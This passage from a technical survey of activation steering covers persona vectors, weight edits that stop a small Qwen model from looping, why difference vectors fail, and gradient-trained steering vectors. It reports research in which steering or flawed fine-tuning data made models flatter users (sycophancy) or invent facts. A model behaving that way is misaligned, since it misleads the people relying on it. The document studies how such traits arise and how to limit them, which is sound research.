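Real vectors may be less concentrated. The first 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 229,376 neurons. If 20,000 of them each had a share of 0.004 per cent, together they would make up 80 per cent of the vector, but any 20 of them would make up only 0.08 per cent.

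Attention can also make the responsible neurons harder to find. Suppose a text mentions a funeral in its first sentence and the researcher records the residual stream at the last token. The neurons that respond to "funeral" are active at that word, and attention heads carry their output to the end of the text. In the sum, this output is part of the attention term, so a search through neurons at the last token would miss them. To find them, the researcher has to trace what the important heads moved back to the neurons at the positions it came from.

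If the recorded token differs between the two prompts, the embedding term can also be large. At the input to the first layer, the stream contains only embeddings, so a vector from there has no contribution from neurons or attention. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector worked even at the first layer, became more effective up to layer 6, and was less effective after that. Some of its effect may therefore have been similar to adding the word "weddings" to the prompt.

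A neuron can contribute a large share of the vector without being the reason it works, because its contribution may have little effect on later layers. The attribution score for its term is $d_j\,(w_j\cdot g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of a logit difference with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$. Ranking neurons by this score and steering with the top few tests directly whether they account for the vector's effect. Shone and Dunlap steered successfully with hand-picked neurons, which suggests that a few terms can often be enough to change a behaviour, though those neurons need not be the largest terms in any difference vector.

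### Persona vectors

Writing hundreds of contrast pairs for every behaviour takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that needs only a personality trait's name and description. The pipeline generates some prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The model answers them, and the persona vector is the difference vector between its answers that show the trait and those that do not.

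The researchers used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concentrated on three undesirable traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination. They also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

The vectors can also be used to measure how far the stream lies in a persona vector's direction. This measure, the projection, is the dot product of the stream with the vector, divided by the vector's length. The researchers gave models system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait to different degrees. The projection, taken before the model started its answer, predicted how strongly the trait would appear. This is a fairly easy test because the instructions differed so much. The prompt would contain fewer signs of a trait that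 emerges gradually in a long conversation.

Anthropic then fine-tuned models on data, such as maths problems with wrong answers, that gave them bad traits. Subtracting the persona vector afterwards reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better in their experiments, limiting the bad traits with little or no loss on MMLU. To see why, suppose a shift of 3 units towards sycophancy would help the model fit the training data. If the researchers add those 3 units themselves, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to produce the shift. When they stop adding the vector after training, the shift disappears.

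The projection can also identify risky training data before fine-tuning. The researchers estimated how far each example in a collection of a million real conversations would move a model along a persona vector. Models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random ones. This remained true after a language model had filtered out examples that openly showed the trait. Surprisingly, the remaining examples included requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

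Other researchers have since reused the pipeline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes work that built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait, and combined them by adding and subtracting. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses similar data to fine-tune one copy of a model towards a trait and another away from it, then takes the difference between their weights instead of their activations.

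### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights. They presented this as a new way to program neural networks, in which a language model reasons directly about weights. But Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that in this experiment Astra wrote Python programs and could run the small model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer might.

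The small model's main problem was that it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened on 93 per cent of the questions. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's solution from its logs. Astra used four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It computed the difference in activations between the looping and productive texts over all their tokens, then rescaled this vector to length 1 to get the direction $u$ for looping.

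Instead of adding a vector while the model ran, Astra changed the output vectors of 64 neurons in each of two layers:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - 6\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u.$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and its output vector has a component of 0.1 along $u$. It normally adds 0.2 in the looping direction. After the edit, it adds −1.0, so it pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. Over all the edited neurons in a layer, the change to the stream is

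$$r \leftarrow r + s\,u, \qquad s = -6\sum_j a_j\,(u\cdot w_j),$$

which is the activation-dependent steering described in the previous section. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured how much these neurons normally write along $u$ and found it to be 40 to 56 per cent larger on looping text than on answers that finish. The edit therefore pushes hardest where the model is looping.

Astra's own trials show that the direction mattered. On practice problems, the unedited model scored about 9 per cent. Removing the component along $u$ from every neuron in the two layers raised the score to 33 per cent, and the final edit raised it to 55 per cent. An edit with a random direction reached only 12.5 per cent.

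ZhiW and colleagues found that a direction built from Astra's short synthetic texts worked substantially better than one built from the small model's real transcripts. This is probably because the synthetic pairs are better matched, with each pair containing the same reasoning with and without repetition. In a real transcript, productive reasoning comes early and loops come late, so the activation difference also includes length, the stage of the solution and whatever made the model get stuck.

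Two other studies compared the same kinds of direction, but disagree about how much the choice matters.

| Study | Source of the direction | Choice of neurons | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Astra's texts | Astra's search | 51.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Model's own answers | 64 per layer with the largest output along it | 27.4% |
| Barry | Astra's texts | Linear program, 8 per layer | 51.7% |
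| Barry | Model's own answers | Linear program, 8 per layer | 47.8% |

The lower pair of results is the fairer comparison, because Barry used the same procedure for both directions. He solved a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find neurons and weights that push strongly on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) changed both the direction and the way of choosing neurons, so either change may explain its 24-point gap. Together, the results suggest that a direction from real transcripts works somewhat worse, but that most of the loss disappears if the steering acts only in the right places. Barry's result also shows that 16 neurons can control the steering strength as well as Astra's 128.

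Steering raised accuracy mostly by letting the model finish answers that were already within its ability, not by improving its mathematical reasoning. Yang and colleagues switched off the small model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, without changing its weights. This raised accuracy from 7.6 to 48.6 per cent, which is 93 per cent of the gain from the edit. They also looked at problems where the unedited model looped in all four attempts. Of the edited model's correct answers to these problems, 97.7 per cent were to ones that the unedited model could solve in at least one of 32 attempts with other generation settings. Barry notes that Astra had no comparable success with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

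In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, to a first-order approximation. The simplest case is a unit whose activation hardly changes from token to token. If its average activation is $\mu$ and a weight edit changes its output vector by $\Delta$, the edit adds about $\mu\Delta$ at every token, as an ordinary steering vector would. Syed found such units in the same Qwen model by training a small set of weights. Replacing one of those trained edits with three fixed vectors, one in each of the first three layers, gave similar accuracy on 96 problems (45.8 per cent, against 42.7 for the edit and 11.5 for the original model).

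A single neuron can control when steering happens. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) repeated the experiment with the same small model. The main edit for mathematics changed only the output vector of neuron 507 in the last layer, by subtracting a direction that contrasts second-guessing with forward progress. According to Syed, this edit of 1,023 numbers raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.45 points.

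## Why difference vectors fail for some behaviours

Subtracting one average from another always gives a vector, whether or not the model represents the behaviour as a single direction. Adding that vector can make the behaviour more likely on average but less likely on many individual prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens.

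The researchers used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about traits and opinions, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. One set tests whether a model prefers small immediate rewards, such as 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week. For each question, they filled in the answer that showed the behaviour, then the other answer, and built a difference vector from the residual stream at the answer token.

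They then added the vector to new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a line to the seven results and called its slope "steerability". If the logit difference rises steadily from −1 without steering to 0.5 at a strength of 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

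Slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions did. Steering hardly changed some behaviours, judging by the median slope.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model, but they based this on only two models. *Steering off Course* tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the success of steering varied substantially, although it covered other methods, such as function vectors.

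### Agreement between contrast pairs

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted in February 2026, examines the contrast pairs as a possible cause. Braun used 36 of the question sets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, built each vector from 250 pairs, and added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1. Braun measured effect size as the change in logit difference on 500 other questions, and reliability by the share of questions on which the logit difference fell. This share was about a third overall, but ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets.

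Let $d_i$ be the activation difference for pair $i$, and $v$ the average of all $n$ differences, which is the steering vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the two:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, reports average agreement of 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and 0.19 in the six least steerable. Across all 36 datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the effect size and −0.78 with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

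Braun's other predictor is separability, which measures how well the two kinds of activation separate along the steering vector. One projects every activation onto the vector, then divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections with the behaviour, and $\mu_-$ and $\sigma_-$ are the same quantities without it. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4, and two bell curves would overlap by about 5 per cent. If both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and the overlap is about 62 per cent. Steering was easier and more reliable on datasets with higher separability. Separability and agreement had a rank correlation of 0.71, so they are not independent evidence.

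Even with an agreement of 0.48, a typical pair's difference is about 60 degrees away from the steering vector. Using more pairs would not change this, because a vector can be an accurate average of the pairs and still describe each one poorly. If everything in a pair's difference apart from the shared part is random, the average of 250 pairs with an agreement of 0.19 would still have a cosine of 0.95 with the true average. Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets.

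Braun also considered whether the differences vary so much in length that a single steering strength would be too weak for some questions and too strong for others. Relative to their average, the lengths varied by similar amounts in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Unlike inconsistent direction, variation in length therefore cannot explain why some of these behaviours are hard to steer. Larger variation could still cause problems, but none of the datasets had it.

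Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the steering vector $v$ shorter. If every difference has length $L$, the agreement is exactly $\lVert v\rVert / L$. In Braun's data, individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. At a strength of 1, behaviours with low agreement therefore got a weaker push, which may explain part of the correlation with effect size. The correlation with the share of questions steered the wrong way is better evidence, because a shorter vector should change the size of an effect more than its sign.

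Braun acknowledges that these are only correlations, and that they come from one model, one method and multiple-choice questions.

### When two groups of pairs cancel

Suppose we want a model to match the user's mood. Each contrast pair consists of a reply that matches and one that does not. If the user is cheerful, the matching reply is cheerful and the other is gloomy. If the user is gloomy, it is the other way round. With three coordinates, of which the first represents cheerfulness, the differences might be:

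| Pairs | Difference |
|---|---|
| Cheerful users | (4, 1, 0) |
| Gloomy users | (−4, 0, 1) |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Average, with 60% cheerful users | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) |

The difference vectors in the two groups point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.94 between them. If the groups are the same size, the average of all the differences has a cosine of only 0.17 with either group and is less than a fifth as long as the individual differences. It also contains nothing about cheerfulness, which accounts for most of the difference between the replies.

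Suppose that adding a vector raises the logit of the matching reply, relative to the other reply, by the dot product of that vector with the group's own difference vector. Adding a group's own difference vector would then raise it by 17. Adding the equally weighted average of the two groups' difference vectors would raise it by only 0.5 for each group.

When 60 per cent of users are cheerful and the rest are gloomy, adding the average difference vector raises the behaviour's score by 3.8 for cheerful users and lowers it by 2.8 for gloomy ones. The mean effect is +1.16, but the score moves the wrong way on 40 per cent of prompts. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions would give the same vector, and no fixed push towards or away from cheerfulness can help both groups.

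However, low agreement is sometimes harmless. In the multiple-choice datasets, the answer that shows the behaviour is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half. If the letter contributes (5, 0, 0) or (−5, 0, 0) and the behaviour always contributes (0, 1, 0), the differences are (5, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 0). Their agreement is only 0.20, but their average is (0, 1, 0), the behaviour's contribution alone. So a researcher who finds low agreement should check how the pairs differ before giving up on the vector.

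### Fifty behaviours in open-ended text

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) seems at first to contradict Braun. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits, and characters such as pirates and Marie Curie. They built each vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored the steered model's answers for the target trait from 0 to 100. The size of the separation between positive and negative examples was almost unrelated to the average trait score, with a correlation of −0.045 and a rank correlation of −0.122. With only 50 behaviours, they could have missed a weak relationship, but they are very unlikely to have missed one as strong as Braun's.

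| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 |
| Task | Choosing between two answers | Writing an answer |
| Predictor | Agreement, and gap divided by spread | Size of the gap |
| Outcome | Change caused by steering | Trait score of the steered answer |
| Steering strength | 1 | Varied from 1 to 20 |

The predictors measure different things. A behaviour with a gap of 10 and a spread of 10 has a $d'$ of 1, while one with a gap of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a $d'$ of 4. The first has the larger gap, but Braun's results suggest that the second would be easier to steer. Bas and Novak describe their gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples, and neither version accounts for spread or direction.

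A large gap can even be a sign of noise. In the previous section's example of noisy pairs, where the true difference has length 2, a single pair typically gives a vector of length 6.7, but the average of 100 pairs has length 2.1. Bas and Novak also found that the gap shrank and steering improved as they added examples.

They also measured a different outcome from Braun's. They did not subtract the unsteered model's trait score, so a model that is already agreeable would score high for agreeableness even if the vector did nothing. They tried many strengths, including some that made the text incoherent, and longer vectors probably do this at lower strengths.

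Bas and Novak's result is in some tension with Braun's data, where the more steerable behaviours had longer steering vectors. If Bas and Novak's gap is the length of the vector, we would expect it to correlate at least weakly and positively with steerability. Their result is good evidence against choosing behaviours by the size of the gap, but it is not a test of directional agreement. Finding out whether Braun's predictors also work for open-ended text would require measuring agreement and $d'$ for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours.

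Newer work provides some evidence that geometry can predict steering outside Braun's setting. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that SAE features whose vectors were close to another feature's vector tended to be less steerable. The rank correlation was −0.49 in the condition with the strongest result.

### Pairs that differ in more than the behaviour

If all the pairs share the same flaw, agreement between their difference vectors will be high. Suppose every text with the behaviour is also more formal than its counterpart. If formality contributes (5, 0, 0) to every difference and the behaviour contributes (0, 1, 0), every difference is (5, 1, 0). Agreement is then 1, and separability would look excellent too. But the vector has a cosine of only 0.20 with the behaviour's direction, so it mostly makes the text more formal.

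Braun's comparison of seven prompt types shows that a difference vector can fail even when the differences between the two sides of each pair are very similar across pairs. The prompts combined up to three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. Leaving out the filled-in answer made the differences much more alike, because the two sides of a pair then differed only in the instruction or the examples. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, 10 pairs were usually enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from the full data.

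Steering was not much more reliable as a result. Braun and colleagues report these averages:

| Elements in the prompt | Effect, all 36 datasets | Wrong way | Effect, six most steerable | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.30 | 33.2% | 2.74 | 17.5% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% | 2.12 | 9.5% |
| Examples | 0.79 | 34.7% | 2.34 | 11.7% |
| Answer and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% | 2.71 | 16.8% |
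| Answer and examples | 0.63 | 42.9% | 2.59 | 22.5% |
| Instruction and examples | 0.99 | 29.9% | 3.15 | 10.3% |
| All three | 0.58 | 42.8% | 2.55 | 22.3% |

An appendix to the same paper gives somewhat different averages for all 36 datasets, with 26 to 41 per cent of questions moving the wrong way. Braun concludes that no prompt type is clearly best and that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour. That seems right for the hardest behaviours, but in the six most steerable datasets, every prompt type without a filled-in answer moved fewer questions the wrong way than any type with one. This is possibly because vectors built from prompts without an answer contain less information about the answer token.

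The seven vectors for a behaviour, one for each prompt type, often pointed in very different directions, with average cosines between prompt types ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors that point in different directions can still have similar effects. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but if only the first coordinate affects the answer, they have the same effect on it. Results from different prompt types matched much less closely on individual questions than on average, and some were negatively correlated.

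### Vectors that encode the answer

Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters so that they would cancel in the average, but the letters still made a difference. Some behaviours were easier to steer when answer A showed the behaviour, and others when answer B did. On yes-or-no questions, steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. In some datasets, these biases explained much of the variation between questions.

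This could happen if the letters do not cancel exactly. If the differences are (5, 1, 0) when the right letter is A and (−4, 1, 0) when it is B, the average is (0.5, 1, 0), which contains a small push towards A. Suppose each unit of the letter coordinate changes the logit difference by 3 and each unit of the behaviour changes it by 1. Steering then raises the logit difference by 2.5 when the behaviour's answer is A, but lowers it by 0.5 when it is B. The vector therefore steers the wrong way on half of the questions, even though it contains twice as much of the behaviour as of the letter.

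The problem is worse when researchers cannot balance the labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradictions, the models almost always output "contradiction" when they were right and "entailment" when they were wrong. The difference between successes and failures therefore mostly reflected which word the model had output. Steering along it makes "contradiction" a more common answer on all inputs, which raises accuracy on contradictions and lowers it on entailments. Taking the first principal component did not solve this, and accuracy on entailments fell to 44.2 per cent.

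*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar lack of specificity in a medical task. The researchers built vectors for several kinds of failure, but on average 88 per cent of each vector lay along a single direction that separated incorrect answers from correct ones. Vectors that share a comparison group will always overlap somewhat, but the figure was only 63 per cent when the failure labels were shuffled. Steering with the shared direction lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs for the task.

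### When the context changes

A vector may also stop working when the prompts differ from those used to build it. Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain questions, then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The effects were smaller on average, but vectors that worked well on the plain questions usually still worked, with a rank correlation between the two settings of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

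One way to tell a poor vector from a difficult setting is to divide the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built in the new setting. If the slopes are 0.6 and 1.2, the ratio is 0.5, meaning the transferred vector has half the effect of the new one. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, although the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the ratio and the difference in behaviour). This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

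*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to steer models towards written reasoning that reflects how they actually reached their answers. It compared the directions of vectors built from different cues in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, where steering changed the behaviour, three of the four cues gave similar vectors. In smaller models, the vectors showed no consistent similarity and steering had no effect. This fits Braun's explanation, though the agreement here is between contexts rather than between pairs. However, the vectors that did not match came from very early layers, which may explain some of the mismatch.

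### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to build better pairs. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares the best answer to a question with incorrect answers to the same question, which cancels out the topic. It then averages over questions with equal weight, so a question with ten wrong answers counts the same as one with two. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses lists of clue words as contrast prompts. It removes lists that contain the target word or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lists differ by more than two tokens in length. About 130 of the 500 candidate lists for each pair of target words remain. These rules remove known flaws, but measuring how much they improve steering would require a comparison with vectors from unfiltered pairs.

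For vectors that encode a label, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes three corrections without testing them:

- **Balance the classes**, so that successes and failures contain the same mix of labels. This needs examples of both outcomes for each label, which are scarce when nearly all mistakes involve the same one.
- **Remove the label direction** from the vector, using the unembedding vectors of the label words. If that direction is (1, 0, 0), the vector (5, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0). A middle layer may represent the label in a different direction, however, and then some of it would remain.
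- **Swap the labels** in copies of the prompts, so that the same reasoning leads to a different word.

More examples help when the problem is noise. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased. Adding examples would not help in the mood case, where the average itself is the problem.

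In that example, the strength has to depend on the input. Half the difference between the two groups is (4, 0.5, −0.5). Adding this vector for cheerful users and subtracting it for gloomy ones raises the logit difference by 16.5 in both cases, almost as much as each group's own vector would. This requires detecting the kind of user from the model's activations, which a simple classifier could probably do.

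There is some evidence that adjusting the strength works in practice. Bas and Novak cite Adaptive Activation Steering, a 2025 method that sets the strength for each input and improved results on truthfulness tasks. Barry's edit of the small Qwen model also supports this. It worked almost as well with a direction from the model's own untidy transcripts, as long as the edit acted mainly on looping text. But adjusting the strength cannot make a direction work if it has nothing to do with the behaviour. In Astra's trials on that model, a random direction hardly helped.

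When a behaviour has no common direction, Braun recommends more flexible methods than adding a constant vector. In the thesis defence, Braun also suggested tuning the layer and strength, combining steering with prompting, or fine-tuning the model, either fully or with a small set of added weights.

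## Steering vectors trained by gradient descent

A researcher can build a difference vector without checking that adding it produces the behaviour. Gradient descent includes this check in every training step. It starts with some vector, adds it to the residual stream, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts the vector slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats. Training changes only the vector's entries, of which there are 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves the model's weights fixed.

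### One gradient or many

Attribution scores for neurons use a gradient once, at the model's current state. That gradient can also serve as a steering vector, because it is the direction in which a very small push raises the target score fastest. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) built such a vector for cases where a tool-using model had chosen the wrong action. For each of 401 errors by a Gemma model, the researchers computed the gradient $g_i$ of the correct action's score minus the wrong action's score, with respect to the output of one MLP layer. They then averaged the directions of the gradients,

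$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert},$$

and rescaled the result to length 1. Dividing each gradient by its own length stops one example from dominating. If two gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 1), their plain average is (5, 0.5), but the average of their directions is (0.5, 0.5). The procedure involves no training or search.

A direction found this way is only reliable for small pushes. Suppose the target score depends on two coordinates of the steering vector through

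$$m(x, y) = 2x - x^2 + 0.5y.$$

The gradient at zero is (2, 0.5), so a small push should go mostly along $x$. But the benefit of $x$ peaks at $x = 1$ and then becomes negative.

| Steering vector | Length | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Small step along the gradient: (0.10, 0.02) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Large step along the gradient: (3.88, 0.97) | 4 | −6.8 |
| Best vector of the same length: (0.94, 3.89) | 4 | 2.9 |

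The large step does worse than no steering at all, and the best vector of that length is 62 degrees away from the gradient. Repeated steps avoid the problem by measuring the slope again each time. If each step is a quarter of the current gradient, the vector goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.125), then to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.375). The first coordinate settles near 1, while the second keeps growing until a limit on the vector's length stops it. (Training software usually minimises, so in practice it descends on the negative of the score.)

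### The training objective

Let $y_i$ be a response that shows the target behaviour and $x_i$ the prompt it answers. Let $p_v$ stand for the model's probabilities with the vector $v$ added, and $p_0$ for its probabilities without it. A typical objective to minimise is

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log p_v(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid z_j)\,\Vert\,p_v(\cdot\mid z_j)\big).$$

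The first term falls as the target responses become more likely. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises changes to the model's predictions on neutral texts $z_j$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes this to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. A change four times as large, to 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.51, so a few large changes add more to the penalty than many small ones with the same total.

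Computing the penalty exactly at every step takes extra passes through the model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) replaces the exact penalty with a quadratic approximation, $\tfrac12 v^\top F v$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in each direction. The researchers estimate $F$ once, without steering, and prove that the gradient of the approximate penalty agrees with that of the exact one to first order in the size of the vector. In the two-word example, the approximation is almost exact for the change to 0.6. For the change to 0.9, it gives a penalty of 0.60 instead of 0.51, and for a change to 0.99, it gives 2.64 instead of 1.61.

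The choice of neutral text also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at an equal KL divergence on neutral sentences, but points out that two directions with the same divergence on those sentences can disrupt a particular task by different amounts. For example, a vector for French might barely change the model's predictions on sentences about the weather and still ruin its arithmetic.

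### Training on preferences

A vector trained to raise the probability of target responses can also promote features those responses share besides the intended behaviour. If the responses are all in pirate talk and also happen to recommend museums, the objective also rewards a vector that makes the model recommend museums. Preference training reduces this problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt.

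Wu and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, RePS, in 2025. As *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes it, the vector has to make the response with the target concept, $y^c$, preferable to a neutral response $y$. Leaving out the scaling terms, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log p_v(y^c\mid x)-\log p_v(y\mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If the log-probabilities are −40 for the pirate answer and −38 for the neutral one, the loss is 2.13. A vector that raises both by 3 leaves the loss unchanged, so if both answers recommend the same museum, promoting museums does not reduce the loss. A vector that changes them to −37 and −40 reduces the loss to 0.05.

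But −60 and −63 would give the same loss of 0.05, even though both answers have become far less likely. A preference objective on its own can therefore reward a vector that damages the text, as long as the vector lowers the neutral answer's probability more than the other answer's.

RePS also trains the vector for suppression, so that removing the stream's component along it favours the neutral response. Cao and colleagues had trained vectors in both directions in 2024, so that adding the vector favours one kind of response and subtracting it favours the opposite.

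### Training on one example

A steering vector computed by averaging needs many contrast pairs to cancel noise, but a trained vector may need only one example because its training objective directly measures its effect on the output. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (2025), Dunefsky and Cohan investigated how well vectors trained on a single example generalise. They argue for the method because large contrastive datasets are often impractical to build and can contain spurious correlations.

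A companion post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, sets out two basic objectives, maximising and minimising the probability of a chosen piece of text after the training prompt. Researchers can also combine the two to make one continuation more likely and another less likely.

In one harmless test, they asked Gemma-2-2B-it what Albert Einstein is best known as and began its answer with the false statement that he was a musician. Normally the model writes something like "Just kidding!" and then gives the right answer. The trained vectors removed "Just kidding!" from every continuation, but the model still switched to correct facts, without warning, rather than inventing a musical career.

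Training only required the vector to make the model avoid the forbidden words, and an abrupt switch to the truth was a fairly natural way to do that, though it first looked like a failure of training. Dunefsky and Cohan checked this by measuring how improbable each kind of continuation was under the base model, given a set of ordinary answers. Consistent fiction was by far the most improbable, while an abrupt switch to the truth was much closer to normal text.

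How well a vector worked depended considerably on its training example. Vectors trained on different examples had very low cosine similarity with one another, even when they had similar effects. If a researcher can get a few more examples, it seems sensible to test each vector on them before using it.

### Training without a target

Gradient descent can even find steering vectors when nobody has specified a behaviour. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner trained vectors only to cause a large change further on in the model. They add a vector $v$ at an early layer, such as layer 6, and compare the stream at a later one, such as layer 10, with its value in the unsteered model. In the simplest form, the objective is to maximise

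$$\sum_t \big\lVert r^{(10)}_t(v)-r^{(10)}_t(0)\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v\rVert = R,$$

where $t$ runs over the token positions and $R$ is a fixed length. Different random starting vectors lead to different solutions. Requiring each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones adds variety.

If the length $R$ is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the text turns into gibberish. In most of Mack and Turner's examples, some length in between gave fluent text with a different behaviour. Random vectors of the same length usually only made the model rephrase its normal answer. Their explanation is that networks are robust to random noise, so a direction with an unusually large downstream effect is probably one that later layers use.

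One of these vectors, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B-Base write out its reasoning before answering and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11 to 63 per cent. Mack and Turner also trained low-rank changes to an MLP layer's output weights, which act like a steering vector that depends on the neurons' activations. One such change, again from a single prompt, made the model do its arithmetic reasoning in Portuguese. These changes need a modest amount of extra memory. According to *On representation steering*, a change of rank $r$ needs $2r$ times the memory of a single vector, so a rank-8 change stores 65,536 numbers instead of 4,096.

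A local version of the method takes much less computation. For a small vector $v$, the change at the later layer is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from one layer to the other. The objective is then about $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$. Its gradient at $v=0$ is zero, so a single gradient there gives no direction. But among vectors of a given length, the top right singular vector of $J$ maximises $\lVert Jv\rVert$. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compute several of these directions in roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. Like the gradient in the example with $x$ and $y$, these directions ignore curvature, which descent at full strength takes into account.

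Neither version lets a researcher choose the behaviour in advance. Training a vector to cause the largest change in later layers may never produce a cheerful tone, for instance, if other directions change those layers more. The methods are therefore more useful for exploring what a model can do than for controlling a particular behaviour.

### Gradients of a separate predictor

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, take gradients of a different function. They train a predictor to recognise a concept from the language model's activations and then find the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive. They use recursive feature machines, which alternate between training a predictor and working out which directions in its input matter:

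1. Run labelled prompts through the language model and record each layer's activations at the last token. As few as 64 prompts can be enough.
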